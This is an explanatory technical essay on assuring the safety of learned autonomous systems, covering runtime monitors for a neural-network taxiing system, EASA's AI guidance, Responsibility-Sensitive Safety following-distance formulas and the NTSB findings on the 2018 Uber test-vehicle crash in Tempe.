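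### A neural network on the taxiway

Auto GCAS guards a human pilot and contains no learned component. The main published standard for aircraft with neural networks is ASTM International's F3269. Its 2017 version covers ways to limit the flight behaviour of drones that contain "complex functions", such as learned components. The aim is for the US aviation regulator, the FAA, to accept the monitors and the architecture as sufficient, so that a manufacturer can improve the complex function without recertifying the whole aircraft.

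*Run-Time Assurance Architecture for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, 2020) explains why ordinary certification doesn't work for learned components. Under DO-178C, the standard for aircraft software, developers show that the software does what its requirements specify and nothing else. They write tests from the requirements and then look for code that the tests never ran, because that code might do something unintended. A neural network can run all its code on every image, and no line of that code corresponds to a requirement such as "stay near the centreline". Cofer's team at Collins Aerospace therefore accepted that the network might behave unexpectedly and designed the rest of the system to keep it from endangering the aircraft.

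In the experiment, a network estimated from camera images how far the aircraft was from the centreline of a runway or taxiway, and the steering used that estimate. The safety requirement was to stay on the paved surface. A second aim was to avoid unnecessary stops, since an aircraft standing on a runway is itself a hazard. Three monitors made their own estimates of the distance from the centreline:

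- The GPS monitor added up velocity measurements. It was usually the preferred one.
- The computer-vision monitor looked for the painted line with conventional edge and pattern detection. It took over if GPS was unavailable or had the larger error.
- The inertial monitor added up acceleration measurements and served as a last resort.

Another monitor checked whether the camera images resembled the network's training data, which helped the system decide when it could resume normal operation after an intervention. The system used the monitors' results to choose one of three commands: normal, slow or halt. The choice depended on where the aircraft was and where it would stop if it braked. Slowing down gives the network time to correct itself and shortens the stopping distance, which is only a ninth as long at 10 knots as at 30. The engineers used formal specifications to generate the components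 that chose the monitor and the command, along with a proof that these components were correct.

To test the system, the team trained networks badly on purpose. They trained one only on morning images and tested it at four in the afternoon, then trained another only on afternoon images and tested it at noon. In both cases the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. The tests show that the architecture can contain a network that fails in a predictable way, but testing a few bad networks can't establish how often the architecture would miss a danger in years of airport traffic.

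The three monitors are also not fully independent. When GPS error is large, the vision monitor can reset the GPS position, and either of them can supply the starting point for the inertial monitor. If the vision monitor mistakes a tar seam for the painted line, the error could spread to all three. The inertial monitor can't correct it, because small errors in acceleration accumulate quickly. A constant error of 0.01 m/s² becomes a position error of 4.5 m after 30 seconds.

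Other researchers have studied similar taxiing networks. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* used simulated runway scenarios to search for failures in an experimental Boeing system and then retrain the network, which reduces how often a monitor has to act. *Assumption Generation for CPS with Machine Learning Components* derives conditions on the network's behaviour that would guarantee the safety of the whole aircraft, and a monitor can then check those conditions. This seems more promising than choosing limits by intuition, although the guarantee depends on how accurate the aircraft model is.

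### From EU principles to EASA's objectives

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has gone further than most regulators in turning the EU's seven requirements into technical demands. The second issue of its concept paper on machine learning, from March 2024, divides the work into four "building blocks". In the first, trustworthiness analysis, the applicant (usually the company seeking approval) describes what the AI will do and who will use it, assesses its safety and security, and answers an aviation version of the EU's checklist. AI assurance covers the learning process, and human factors covers the people who work with the system. The last block, safety risk mitigation, deals with the risk that remains.

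Each block contains numbered objectives. For robustness, the developer must provide evidence that it has found and corrected errors in the learning process and that the model performs adequately on data it hasn't seen. One human-factors objective is that the system should diagnose a failure and present the relevant information to the user. The objectives still don't set pass marks, but an inspector can ask for a specific document or test for each one.

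Runtime assurance can help when this evidence is incomplete. EASA accepts that engineers may not be able to explain or verify a neural network completely. In two consecutive objectives, it asks the applicant to determine whether the remaining risk calls for another layer of protection and, if so, to provide it. EASA's main suggestion is to monitor the AI's output and, if necessary, disable the AI and recover using a traditional backup system, which is essentially the Simplex architecture. EASA may also require the backup to be independent of the AI. The extra layer can make up for gaps in explainability and in evidence about the learning process, but not for a weak safety assessment.

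EASA also limits where learned components may be used. Aviation grades software by the consequences of its failure, with level A the most critical. For now, EASA will accept networks trained on labelled examples only at level C or below, and systems trained without labels only at level D. Sha describes a precedent for letting less trusted software command more trusted software, in which a level A autopilot takes its commands from a flight guidance system too complex to certify above level C. However, EASA doesn't allow applicants to lower the level of items inside the learned component, which probably limits how far they can use a good monitor to excuse a carelessly developed network.

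The concept paper applies its method to an automatic taxiing system proposed by Boeing, in which the pilots provide much of the protection. They approve the route before the aircraft follows it, can ask the system for explanations, and can intervene or switch it off. The system acts without their approval only when it reads the taxi instructions back to ground control. In the Collins design, by contrast, the monitors can slow the aircraft without waiting for anyone to notice a problem. The two approaches can be combined, and EASA (2026) itself warned in a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators that simply placing a human "in the loop" is not enough.

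None of these objectives is binding yet. On 10 November 2025 EASA published its first proposed AI rules, which respond to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. They cover AI that assists people or cooperates with them. Bailey (2025), in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation*, reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to fit this general framework into the rules for each field of aviation. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported that by September 2026 EASA had neither published the second proposal nor responded to comments on the first, whose comment period had closed in March. EASA released a draft third issue of the concept paper that June, with comments due by 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, and "advanced automation", in which the human may be remote or absent.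 Embodied autonomous systems in the full sense have therefore only just entered the guidance, and the proposed rules don't cover them.

### Where the guarantee fails

The proof behind a Simplex system applies to the state the monitor measures, which may differ from the true state. If the drone's sensor reads 3 m too long, the drone is only 10 m from the wall when the monitor reacts at a measured 13 m, and it crashes even though the proof is valid. A second sensor does not help if the same cause makes both sensors fail. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) points out that ordinary redundancy remains vulnerable to correlated faults, which are common in learned components, and recommends using different algorithms or different kinds of sensor. Auto GCAS has a similar weakness because it relies on a stored map, so it can't avoid a mast missing from the map.

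Hardware can also differ from the model used to design the monitor. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a robotic arm for grasping space debris, for which researchers wrote 20 formal requirements. The monitors detected faults that the researchers deliberately introduced, but some requirements that appeared to hold in simulation conflicted with the physical machine's limits. The drone, for example, might brake at 4 m/s² in a tailwind instead of 5, which would lengthen its stopping distance from 10 to 12.5 m.

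Some machines have no safe simple controller. An F-16 can pull up because the sky above it is usually empty, and a taxiing aircraft can usually stop. A drone inspecting an underground mine can do neither safely when it loses its signal. If it lands where it is, people may have to enter the hazardous area to fetch it, and a collision could in the worst case cause a fire or an explosion. Farrell and colleagues report on a project that gave such a drone the ability to retrace its path and land safely. This is a reasonable fallback, but the drone must navigate without GPS and avoid obstacles on the way, so the "simple" controller needs much of the complex one's ability, and there is less to gain from switching to it.

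The most serious limit of runtime assurance for learned perception is that engineers have to write the danger as a condition on the state. Farrell and colleagues describe a monitor that checks one such condition in a simulated warehouse, whether a gantry robot is too close to a worker. But to check whether a perception network has overlooked a child, a monitor would have to find the child itself. Cofer raises this problem by asking whether engineers can define monitors and backups that are easier to verify than the network. On the taxiway they could, because GPS measures position without interpreting an image. But an aircraft that perfectly follows the centreline of the wrong taxiway still satisfies the Collins requirement, and none of the monitors would report a problem.

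*Synergistic Simplex* tries to extend the architecture to perception, and developers have put related checks around learned driving plans and robot models. Such a monitor may not need to recognise a child to brake for one. It can use lidar to detect that something solid is in the way and brake for any obstacle, though it would then also brake for a drifting plastic bag.

Other road users make the switching condition harder to write, because the recoverable set then depends on what they do next. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes a method that calculates where an automated vehicle could end up and switches to a safety controller if that region overlaps with an obstacle or with the predicted region of another vehicle. The prediction assumes that the other vehicle keeps its speed and direction for a short time. If the other vehicle brakes hard instead,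 the automated vehicle may already be too close to stop. Assuming the worst possible behavior from every other driver would avoid this error, but the automated vehicle could then hardly enter a busy road.

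## Responsibility-Sensitive Safety: a formula for keeping a safe distance

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, of the Israeli driver-assistance company Mobileye, proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017). The model is a compromise between assuming the worst of other drivers and assuming that they will carry on as before. It requires a car to be ready only for the worst that other road users might reasonably do. The idea comes from the legal duty of care, under which people must take reasonable care not to harm others. RSS expresses this duty as inequalities, which a component separate from the planner can check while the car drives.

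The researchers wanted a formula because they thought test driving could never prove a car safe enough. Human drivers in the United States have about one fatal accident per million hours. If the public expects machines to be a thousand times safer, a developer would need to drive about a billion hours, or 30 billion miles, to show it, and would have to start again after every change to the planning software. A crash-free test could also mislead the developer, because a car that averages one crash every N hours has about a 37% chance of driving N hours without one.

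RSS has five rules. A car must not hit another from behind, cut in recklessly, or insist on its right of way. It must take care where its view is blocked, and it must avoid a crash if it can do so without causing another. The first rule leads to the best-known formula.

### Deriving the following distance

Two cars are driving in the same lane when the front one suddenly brakes. The formula uses six quantities:

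- vr and vf are the speeds of the rear and front cars.
- ρ (rho) is the rear car's response time, before it starts to brake.
- a is the rear car's greatest possible acceleration during that time.
- bmin is the least braking that the rear car can be relied on to achieve.
- bmax is the hardest braking that the rear car has to expect from the front car.

The front car travels vf²/(2·bmax) before it stops, by the same formula as for the delivery robot. In the worst case the rear car is accelerating when the front car brakes. It then covers vr·ρ + ½·a·ρ² during the response time, reaches a speed of vr + ρ·a, and needs another (vr + ρ·a)²/(2·bmin) to stop. The gap at the start has to make up the difference:

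d = max(0, vr·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (vr + ρ·a)²/(2·bmin) − vf²/(2·bmax)).

Comparing the two stopping points is enough as long as bmin is no greater than bmax. Once the cars have the same speed, the front one slows down at least as fast as the rear one, so the gap can't grow again before both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest either at the beginning or at the end.

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, showed that the formula can fail if the rear car has the better brakes. Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s, with ρ = 0.5 s and a = 2 m/s², and the rear car brakes at 8 m/s² but the front car at 4. The formula gives a distance of zero, because the rear car would stop well short of the front car's stopping point. But the rear car gains 0.75 m during its response time and another 1.1 m before the speeds match, so it needs a gap of almost 2 m.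 They added a second formula for such cases and confirmed the original for ordinary ones. Koopman and Osyk worked for a safety consultancy and Weast for Intel, which owned Mobileye and paid for the study.

In an ordinary case, with both cars at 20 m/s (72 km/h), ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², bmin = 4 m/s² and bmax = 8 m/s², the distance is

10 + 0.25 + 21²/8 − 20²/16 = 40.4 m.

If the rear car can be relied on to brake at 8 m/s², the third term halves and the distance falls to 12.8 m. Other changes have equally large effects:

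| Situation, with both cars at 20 m/s and a = 2 m/s² | ρ | bmin | bmax | Safe distance | Time gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting values | 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 40 m | 2.0 s |
| Rear car has stronger assured braking | 0.5 s | 8 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 13 m | 0.6 s |
| Rear car responds more slowly | 1.5 s | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 73 m | 3.7 s |
| Front car may brake harder | 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | 10 m/s² | 45 m | 2.3 s |
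| Front car may stop dead | 0.5 s | 4 m/s² | no limit | 65 m | 3.3 s |
| Rear car on ice, front car on dry road | 0.5 s | 1 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 206 m | 10.3 s |
| Both cars on ice | 0.5 s | 1 m/s² | 1 m/s² | 31 m | 1.5 s |

The gap in the last row is shorter than on a dry road because the distance depends heavily on how much better the front car brakes than the rear one. The rear car may use the 31 m gap only if the front car is certain to have no more grip than the rear car.

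*Extending Responsibility-Sensitive Safety for the Assessment of Offloaded Autonomous Driving Services* (2026) is about designs that move computing out of the car, where network delay adds to the response time. With the starting values, a delay of a tenth of a second adds about 3 m to the safe distance.

The formula gives an exact distance in every row, but the designer has to choose which row to use. The starting values happen to give the two-second rule, and changing one assumption about the brakes cuts the gap by two thirds.

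### The proper response and its guarantee

Under RSS, a situation is dangerous when the gap is shorter than d. The rear car must then make a "proper response". During the response time, it may accelerate at no more than a. It must then brake at bmin or harder until the gap is safe again or it has stopped. If it is already stopped, it must not set off. The front car must not brake harder than bmax.

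The proof that the rear car never hits the front one is by induction. The rear car sets off only when the gap is safe, and there can be no collision while the gap stays safe. If the gap becomes too short, the definition of d guarantees enough room for the proper response, which ends either in a safe gap or in a stop. The same argument then applies to every later dangerous situation. The component that checks the rule therefore needs only the current gap, the two speeds and the parameters, and doesn't have to predict the traffic minutes ahead.

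Cars driving side by side are always too close lengthwise, so RSS also defines a safe sideways distance. A situation is dangerous only if both distances are too short, and the proper response depends on which distance became too short last. For example, if a neighbour drifts towards the car, each has to stop moving sideways towards the other. A car works out its limits for each neighbour separately and obeys the strictest. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that these limits could conflict if the front car also had to speed up for anyone approaching fast from behind, because it might have to brake for another car at the same time.

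If all road users keep to the assumptions and respond properly, no crash occurs, an outcome the researchers call "utopia". A single RSS car among human drivers is guaranteed only not to cause a crash. Others can still hit it. For example, a car in the middle lane of a full motorway cannot avoid a neighbour who steers into it.

Later work has strengthened the mathematics behind RSS. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) uses the theorem prover KeYmaera X to show that the lengthwise rule prevents collisions, and derives monitors that check whether a simulated car behaves as the proof requires. *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) fits RSS into the Simplex architecture, with the proper response as the backup controller.

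The rules for pedestrians show how RSS assigns responsibility. A person standing in a residential street could move about 50 cm before stopping again, if they take half a second to respond and can accelerate and brake at 2 m/s², so the car must be able to stop outside a circle of that radius around them. But the car may assume that a person waiting on the pavement at a red light will stay there, and can drive past at normal speed. If they step out too late for the car to stop, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues hold that the car is not responsible. Fernández Llorca and Gómez, by contrast, want a car to slow down for a child at the kerb. RSS could accommodate this with different parameters for children, but somebody would have to decide to include them.

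### When the assumptions fail

The first assumption is that the car perceives its surroundings correctly. *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2025) points out that nobody can guarantee the first rule if the perception system misses the car in front. The checking component would have no gap to compare with d, so it would detect no violation.

Weast (2020), in *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach*, proposes two independent sensing channels, which help only if they don't share a blind spot. He also argues that engineers can use RSS to identify which perception errors matter. Overlooking an object 50 m off the side of the road, for example, would not change what the car has to do. A developer can replay recorded drives, compare the detector's output with what was really there, and count only the errors that would have prevented a proper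 response. This is a far better requirement for a detector than an average score, but it is useful only in testing, because a car on the road has no record of what it has missed.

The second assumption is that the car has an accurate estimate of how well it can brake. Koopman and colleagues list many reasons why it might not, including slopes, worn or overheated brakes, puddles, and bends, which leave the tyres less grip for braking. Even average road conditions are a poor guide, because one car may brake on a cleared strip while the car behind is on ice. They calculated safe distances for two cars at 25 m/s (90 km/h) across a wide range of braking abilities and got results from 1.4 m to 727 m.

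A wrong value can have serious consequences. Suppose a car keeps the 13 m gap given in the table because its designers assumed it could brake at 8 m/s², but it manages only 4 m/s². If the front car brakes at 8 m/s², the rear car hits it with a speed difference of about 11 m/s, or 39 km/h, even though it followed its rule throughout. Always designing for the worst case isn't practical either, since a car that left a gap of more than half a kilometre on a summer's day would be useless.

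Koopman and colleagues propose dividing the operational design domain into many small ones, such as "flat dry motorway" or "hill with possible ice". Each has its own limits on the parameters, so engineers can prove the rule safe within it and test the worst case physically. The car then has to identify which set of conditions it is in, for which it can use indirect evidence. It should allow for ice on a bridge when the temperature is near freezing, even before it detects any, and for a child following a ball that rolls into the street. The only remaining uncertainty is whether the car has identified the right set of conditions.

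Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *VLM-CASE*, use a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, to answer that question. Every two seconds the model classifies the road surface, weather, time of day and lighting from the front camera's image. The system converts these labels into friction and visibility values, which tighten or relax the RSS-based limits on a controller that runs 20 times a second. In simulation, the car completed every trial across a range of weather and lighting and did better than a conventional controller. However, the only road-surface labels are dry, wet and snow, so black ice has no label. The proof also holds only when the labels are right, so the car's safety again depends on a learned component.

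The third assumption is that other people behave reasonably. Koopman and colleagues note that most vehicles aren't designed to brake harder than 1 g (9.8 m/s²), so some ordinary cars may brake harder than the 8 m/s² in the example. If the front car brakes at 9.8 m/s², a rear car that kept the full 40 m and brakes at 4 m/s² still hits it at about 6 m/s. A front car that strikes a fallen boulder stops faster than brakes could stop it, and one that swerves can reveal a stationary vehicle much closer than d.

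Weast replies that a car guaranteed not to hit any possible front car would have to treat each one as a racing car. It would keep enormous gaps, slow down traffic and annoy other drivers. Weast remarks that the safest automated car is the one that never leaves the garage. This is a fair answer to anyone who wants an absolute guarantee, but it also means that "no crash" in the theorem covers only the crashes that the parameters account for. A manufacturer that chooses its own bmax decides, within the model, which rear-end collisions are its fault.

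### Evidence on safety and traffic flow

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2019), in *Vision Zero*, extended RSS to cars with human drivers. Automatic emergency braking usually acts when a collision is one or two seconds away at the current difference in speed. If a car at 10 m/s follows another at 9.99 m/s, a system with a two-second threshold doesn't react until the gap is 2 cm. Their alternative brakes gently as soon as the gap becomes unsafe. This makes false alarms less dangerous, since gentle braking doesn't jolt passengers or cause rear-end collisions, so designers can make the system more sensitive and let it work at motorway speeds.

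They estimate that this would prevent about 99% of front-to-rear crashes. For comparison, they cite a US study in which cars with collision warnings and emergency braking had 64% fewer front-to-rear crashes with injuries. The two figures are not comparable, because the 64% comes from accident data, whereas the 99% rests on assuming that hardware, software or perception fails in fewer than one in a hundred dangerous situations.

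According to *On the Development of Autonomous Vehicle Safety Distance by an RSS Model*, RSS covers about 99% of the accident scenarios described by the US road safety regulator, and gave suitable results in tests on 37 of them. This suggests that the rules are broad enough, but it doesn't show how often real cars would meet the assumptions behind them.

Mobileye also claims that its approach doesn't reduce road capacity, because it doesn't change speeds. Lowering a limit from 50 to 30 km/h, by contrast, lengthens journeys by two thirds. But capacity depends on gaps as well as speed. If every car is 4.5 m long and travels at 20 m/s, a lane carries about 4,200 cars an hour with gaps of 13 m and about 1,600 with gaps of 40 m. Whether the claim is true may therefore depend on the parameters chosen. *Safe Arrival Scheduling at Constraint Waypoints in UAM Corridors* (2026), which applies RSS to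 air taxis, likewise notes that the rule's effect on traffic flow is not guaranteed. *Impact of automated driving regulations on traffic flow* (Mattas, Albano and colleagues, 2024) observes that the international rules on automated driving inevitably affect traffic flow but cover it only marginally.

Yang and colleagues summarise three studies that fitted the RSS parameters to recordings of human drivers, and conclude that values which match average human behaviour may be too risky in bad conditions and too cautious in good ones. *ScenePilot* (2026), which generates difficult test scenarios, treats the standard RSS distances as deliberately conservative. This is desirable on the road but not when searching for situations that a car could only just survive, so the system uses a version of RSS closer to the physical limits.

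### IEEE 2846 and the choice of parameters

Shalev-Shwartz and his colleagues argued in 2017 that regulation, rather than manufacturers alone, should set the numbers in the formula, because these numbers determine what one driver may assume about another. They said the values could differ between robots and humans, and for wet or icy roads.

The main standard to take up the idea, IEEE 2846 from the engineers' association IEEE (2022), leaves this open. For a set of traffic scenarios, it lists the minimum assumptions about other road users' reasonably foreseeable behaviour that developers must consider in their safety models, such as how hard the car in front may brake. The standard doesn't require the RSS formula, and it leaves the values to developers, so two companies can use quite different following distances and both comply. IEEE's working group also excludes errors of perception and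 prediction from the standard's scope, and states that the standard does not guarantee the safety of the whole system. A companion guide, IEEE (2024), describes ways to find and check suitable values. IEEE has since approved an amendment, 2846a-2025, with the same exclusions.

Developers often settle on a value that follows local custom. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024), which looks for dangerous moments in drone recordings of German motorways, sets bmin at 6 m/s² so that the RSS distance roughly matches a German rule of thumb. Under this rule, drivers should leave a gap in metres equal to half their speed in km/h. With the paper's other values, the formula gives 48 m at 100 km/h, close to the rule's 50 m. At 200 km/h it gives 127 m instead of 100 m, because braking distances grow with the square of the speed. Weast defends such local choices. He calls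 the balance between safety and usefulness "culturally sensitive" and writes that a safe distance in Germany may not be one in Italy.

It would make sense for the manufacturer and a public body to each set some of the values. The response time, the acceleration during it and the assured braking are properties of the manufacturer's own car, so the manufacturer can propose those values and an authority can test them on wet roads and with worn tyres. The front car's hardest braking is an assumption about other road users, who bear part of the risk if it is too low and wait in longer queues if it is too high. A public body should set that value, and could publish its reasons and revise the figure as accident data come in.

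Public bodies can also choose poor driver models. UN Regulation 157, which covers Level 3 automated driving on motorways, uses models of a "competent and careful" driver to separate the crashes that a system must avoid from those that nobody could prevent. *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles*, a study by the Joint Research Centre, simulated a driver who obeys RSS for the same purpose. *Validation of human benchmark models for automated driving system approval* (2025) compared the regulation's own models with real drivers in critical situations and found that the models did not behave like the competent and careful drivers they were supposed to represent.

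## The Uber test-vehicle crash of 2018 and the safety case

RSS assumes that a car has the correct positions and speeds for everyone around it. On the evening of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, an automated Uber test car hit Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed a bicycle across a wide road, away from any crossing. She died at the scene. The car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact and tracked her until then, but it never correctly predicted where she was going.

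The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash, and its report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs it largely from the car's recordings. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber had added a lidar, eight radars, eleven cameras and its own automated driving system. It was travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h), the speed limit, on a dry road with street lighting. A paid operator sat in the driver's seat to take over if necessary. No sensor reported a fault.

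The last column of the table is an estimate, based on the NTSB's speeds and distances, of how hard the car would have had to brake from that moment to stop before reaching Herzberg:

| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None | 1.8 m/s² |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary | 2 m/s² |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary | 2.5 m/s² |
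| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | 2.7 m/s² |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the next lane | 3 to 4 m/s² |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary, then along the next lane | 4 m/s² |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; the car plans to steer around it | 7 m/s² |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; a one-second delay begins | More than 8 m/s² |
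| 0.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane; the delay ends and an alarm sounds | Impossible |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 mph (63 km/h). The operator began to steer 0.02 seconds before the impact and braked 0.7 seconds after it. Gentle braking would have prevented the crash if it had begun when the radar first detected Herzberg. By the time the system identified an emergency, the car needed to brake harder than the 7 m/s² that Uber allowed.

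### Requirements the design lacked

The system predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and from a goal that depended on its class. The goal for a vehicle in a lane, for example, was to continue along that lane. Whenever the class changed, the system discarded the earlier positions. The one remaining position gave no speed or direction, so the system repeatedly predicted that Herzberg would stay where she was. When one class lasted long enough, it predicted that she would travel along the next lane, as a car or a cyclist would.

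The missing requirement for the link between perception and prediction is that the system must keep an object's past positions when the object's class changes. A tester can check this by replaying recorded drives and changing the labels at random. Keeping the positions probably matters more than a better classification score, because the planner can brake for something crossing the road at walking pace without an exact label for it.

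Herzberg might have died even if the system had correctly classified her as a pedestrian. The system never gave pedestrians outside a crossing the goal of crossing the road. It could use only their movement to predict that they would cross, and only while it continuously classified them as pedestrians. Yet operators told the NTSB that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crossings while the cars were driving themselves, and Uber used motorised dummies to train operators for such encounters. Under ISO 21448, this was an insufficient specification, like the list that leaves out an uncommon road sign. The prediction component needed a requirement to treat crossing as possible for any pedestrian, wherever they are.

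The one-second delay, or "action suppression", applied when avoiding a collision would take very hard or sudden braking. It gave the system time to check the hazard and the operator time to take over. Uber introduced it because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake violently. After the delay, the car would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. If not, it sounded an alarm and began to slow gradually.

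The second rule is especially hard to defend, because a slower impact is less likely to kill. If the car had braked at 7 m/s² as soon as the system identified the emergency, it would have hit Herzberg at roughly 30 km/h. But Uber also capped the rate at which deceleration could increase at 5 m/s³. At that rate, the car would have needed 7/5 = 1.4 seconds to reach 7 m/s², and it had only 1.2 seconds left.

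A better requirement would be to start braking as soon as the system predicts a collision, even if this can only reduce the speed of impact. A separate limit on false alarms would push the developer towards better sensing instead of a delay. Uber later removed the delay and raised the jerk limit to 20 m/s³, which cuts the build-up of braking to 0.35 seconds. It reported no increase in false alarms, although by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph.

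The Volvo also came with its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, in effect a simpler component that could have overruled Uber's complex one. Uber's system switched these features off whenever it was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the brake module had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands.

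Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements, assuming ideal sensors. The car's emergency braking avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to less than 10 mph in the other three. These are the manufacturer's own results, but Thatcham Research in the UK also recreated the crash on a closed course, and a standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed down significantly.

The corresponding requirement is that an independent emergency brake must stay active while the automated system drives. This requires radars that don't interfere with each other and a brake module that can rank commands. Uber and Volvo had achieved both by December 2018, so the conflict between the systems was solvable.

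Preventing the crash was left to the operator, who was streaming a television programme on her phone. She was looking down towards the phone for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads. She looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up about one second before it. The NTSB estimates that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash. The system did not alert her when the delay began, so the alarm sounded only 0.2 seconds before the impact.

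The operator's conduct was extreme, but the design relied on a person to monitor automation, which people do badly. The NTSB notes that people who monitor automation tend to become more complacent the less often it fails, and this operator had completed the route 73 times in automated mode. Uber had also cut the crew from two people to one less than five months before the crash, whereas other companies, such as Cruise, used two (Fortune, 2019).

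If a person is the fallback, the architecture needs a runtime monitor for that person. It should detect within a few seconds that the operator has looked away, then warn the operator or slow the car. Uber's cars already had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings. After the crash, Uber brought back a second person in each car and installed a camera system that sounds a chime and alerts a supervisor.

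### The Board's findings on safety management

The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system as the probable cause. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. Two other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross the road where she did while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

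The contributing factors are more useful to a designer than the probable cause. Nobody can specify an operator who never gets distracted, but Uber could have kept the other layers of protection. Its self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees but no safety department, dedicated safety manager or formal safety plan. The head of operations also had to manage safety, despite lacking experience in safety management.

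The division had rules but enforced them inconsistently. It prohibited phone use while driving, and between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 operators breaking this rule and dismissed nine of them. More operators probably broke it, since the division checked the recordings infrequently and usually only after someone reported a possible violation.

The NTSB recommended that Uber finish introducing a safety management system with four parts: safety policy, risk management, assurance that the controls work, and promotion of safety among staff. It also wanted the US road safety regulator to require developers to submit safety self-assessments, which the regulator would evaluate. Submission was voluntary at the time, and 16 developers had submitted an assessment, while 62 had permits to test in California.

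Uber reran the crash in simulation with software from September 2018. The new version classified Herzberg correctly and braked more than four seconds before the original impact. This shows that Uber had fixed the known problem, but it doesn't show whether the software still failed to account for other things people do in the street. To find those omissions, someone has to write down what the car's safety depends on.

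### Claims, arguments, evidence and assumptions

The safety case is older than automated driving. Lieu (2021), in a presentation for the self-driving company Aurora, traces it to a 1990 recommendation by the inquiry into the Piper Alpha oil platform disaster. Uber announced its own safety case framework in July 2019 and invited other companies to use it. Quartz reported that the framework starts from the claim that Uber's "self-driving vehicles are acceptably safe to operate on public roads" and works down from that claim.

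A safety case has four main elements:

- A claim is a statement that can be true or false, such as "the brakes respond within one second".
- An argument explains why narrower claims, or certain pieces of evidence, are enough to support a broader claim.
- Evidence includes test results, analyses and inspection records.
- An assumption is something that the argument needs but doesn't prove.

Uber's framework had five top-level principles: proficient, fail-safe, continuously improving, resilient and trustworthy (Kenner, 2019, *Consensus Safety Measurement Methodologies for ADS-equipped Vehicles Workshop*). Aurora, which later bought Uber's self-driving division, uses the same five headings. Under "fail-safe", for example, Aurora claims that the vehicle is acceptably safe when it has faults and failures. In *Safety Case Framework development and tailoring* (2021), Aurora explains that such claims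 are needed because evidence is not meaningful unless it supports a claim.

A framework sets out claims without the evidence for them, so it is not a complete safety case. In *Uber Advanced Technologies Group publishes its "Safety Case Framework"*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Thomas (2019) objected that the framework did not address the most difficult problems, which were deciding what level of safety is sufficient and proving that a developer's cars had reached it. He wanted Uber to work out one of the hardest goals in detail. Martin (2019) replied on the same list that the industry still had a long way to go but was on the right track.

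A small example can show the level of detail that Thomas was asking for. Suppose a car travels at 20 m/s, about the speed in Tempe, and brakes at 5 m/s² after a delay of one second. It needs

20 × 1 + 20² / (2 × 5) = 60 m

to stop. A fragment of a safety case for "the vehicle responds to a pedestrian outside a crossing" could look like this:

| Element | Content | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Main claim | On dry, lit streets, at up to 20 m/s, the vehicle does not hit a pedestrian who is walking across the road outside a crossing | Claims 1 to 4 |
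| Argument | The vehicle needs 60 m to stop. It must therefore detect the pedestrian by then, predict the crossing and brake in time, with a second system in case one of these steps fails | The calculation above and an analysis of how each step could fail |
| Claim 1: tracking | The system detects the pedestrian at 60 m or more and keeps their past positions if their class changes | Night tests with people pushing bicycles and prams; replays with altered labels |
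| Claim 2: prediction | The system considers crossing possible for every pedestrian and every unidentified moving object | Review of the specification; simulated and staged crossings |
| Claim 3: braking | The vehicle brakes at 5 m/s² or harder within one second of the pedestrian coming within 60 m | Timed track tests with the computer under full load |
| Claim 4: backup | An independent emergency brake acts if the driving system does not | Tests with the driving system disabled on purpose; radar interference tests |
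| Assumptions | The pedestrian is already crossing and in full view at 60 m; the tyres and road allow braking at 5 m/s² | Street surveys, tyre inspections and friction measurements |

The fragment covers only cases that meet its assumptions. It doesn't cover a child who runs out from between parked cars 20 m ahead, because that child isn't in view at 60 m. The developer needs another claim for that case, and probably a lower speed on streets with parked cars. Rain also requires a separate calculation.

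The Tempe car would have failed this case. It detected Herzberg early enough, but it discarded her past positions, didn't allow for the possibility that she might cross, delayed braking and had no active emergency brake. But a developer keen to start testing could have written a much weaker fragment whose only supporting claim was that a trained operator would take over. The developer could have cited as evidence the roughly 50,000 trips that Uber's cars had already made along this route.

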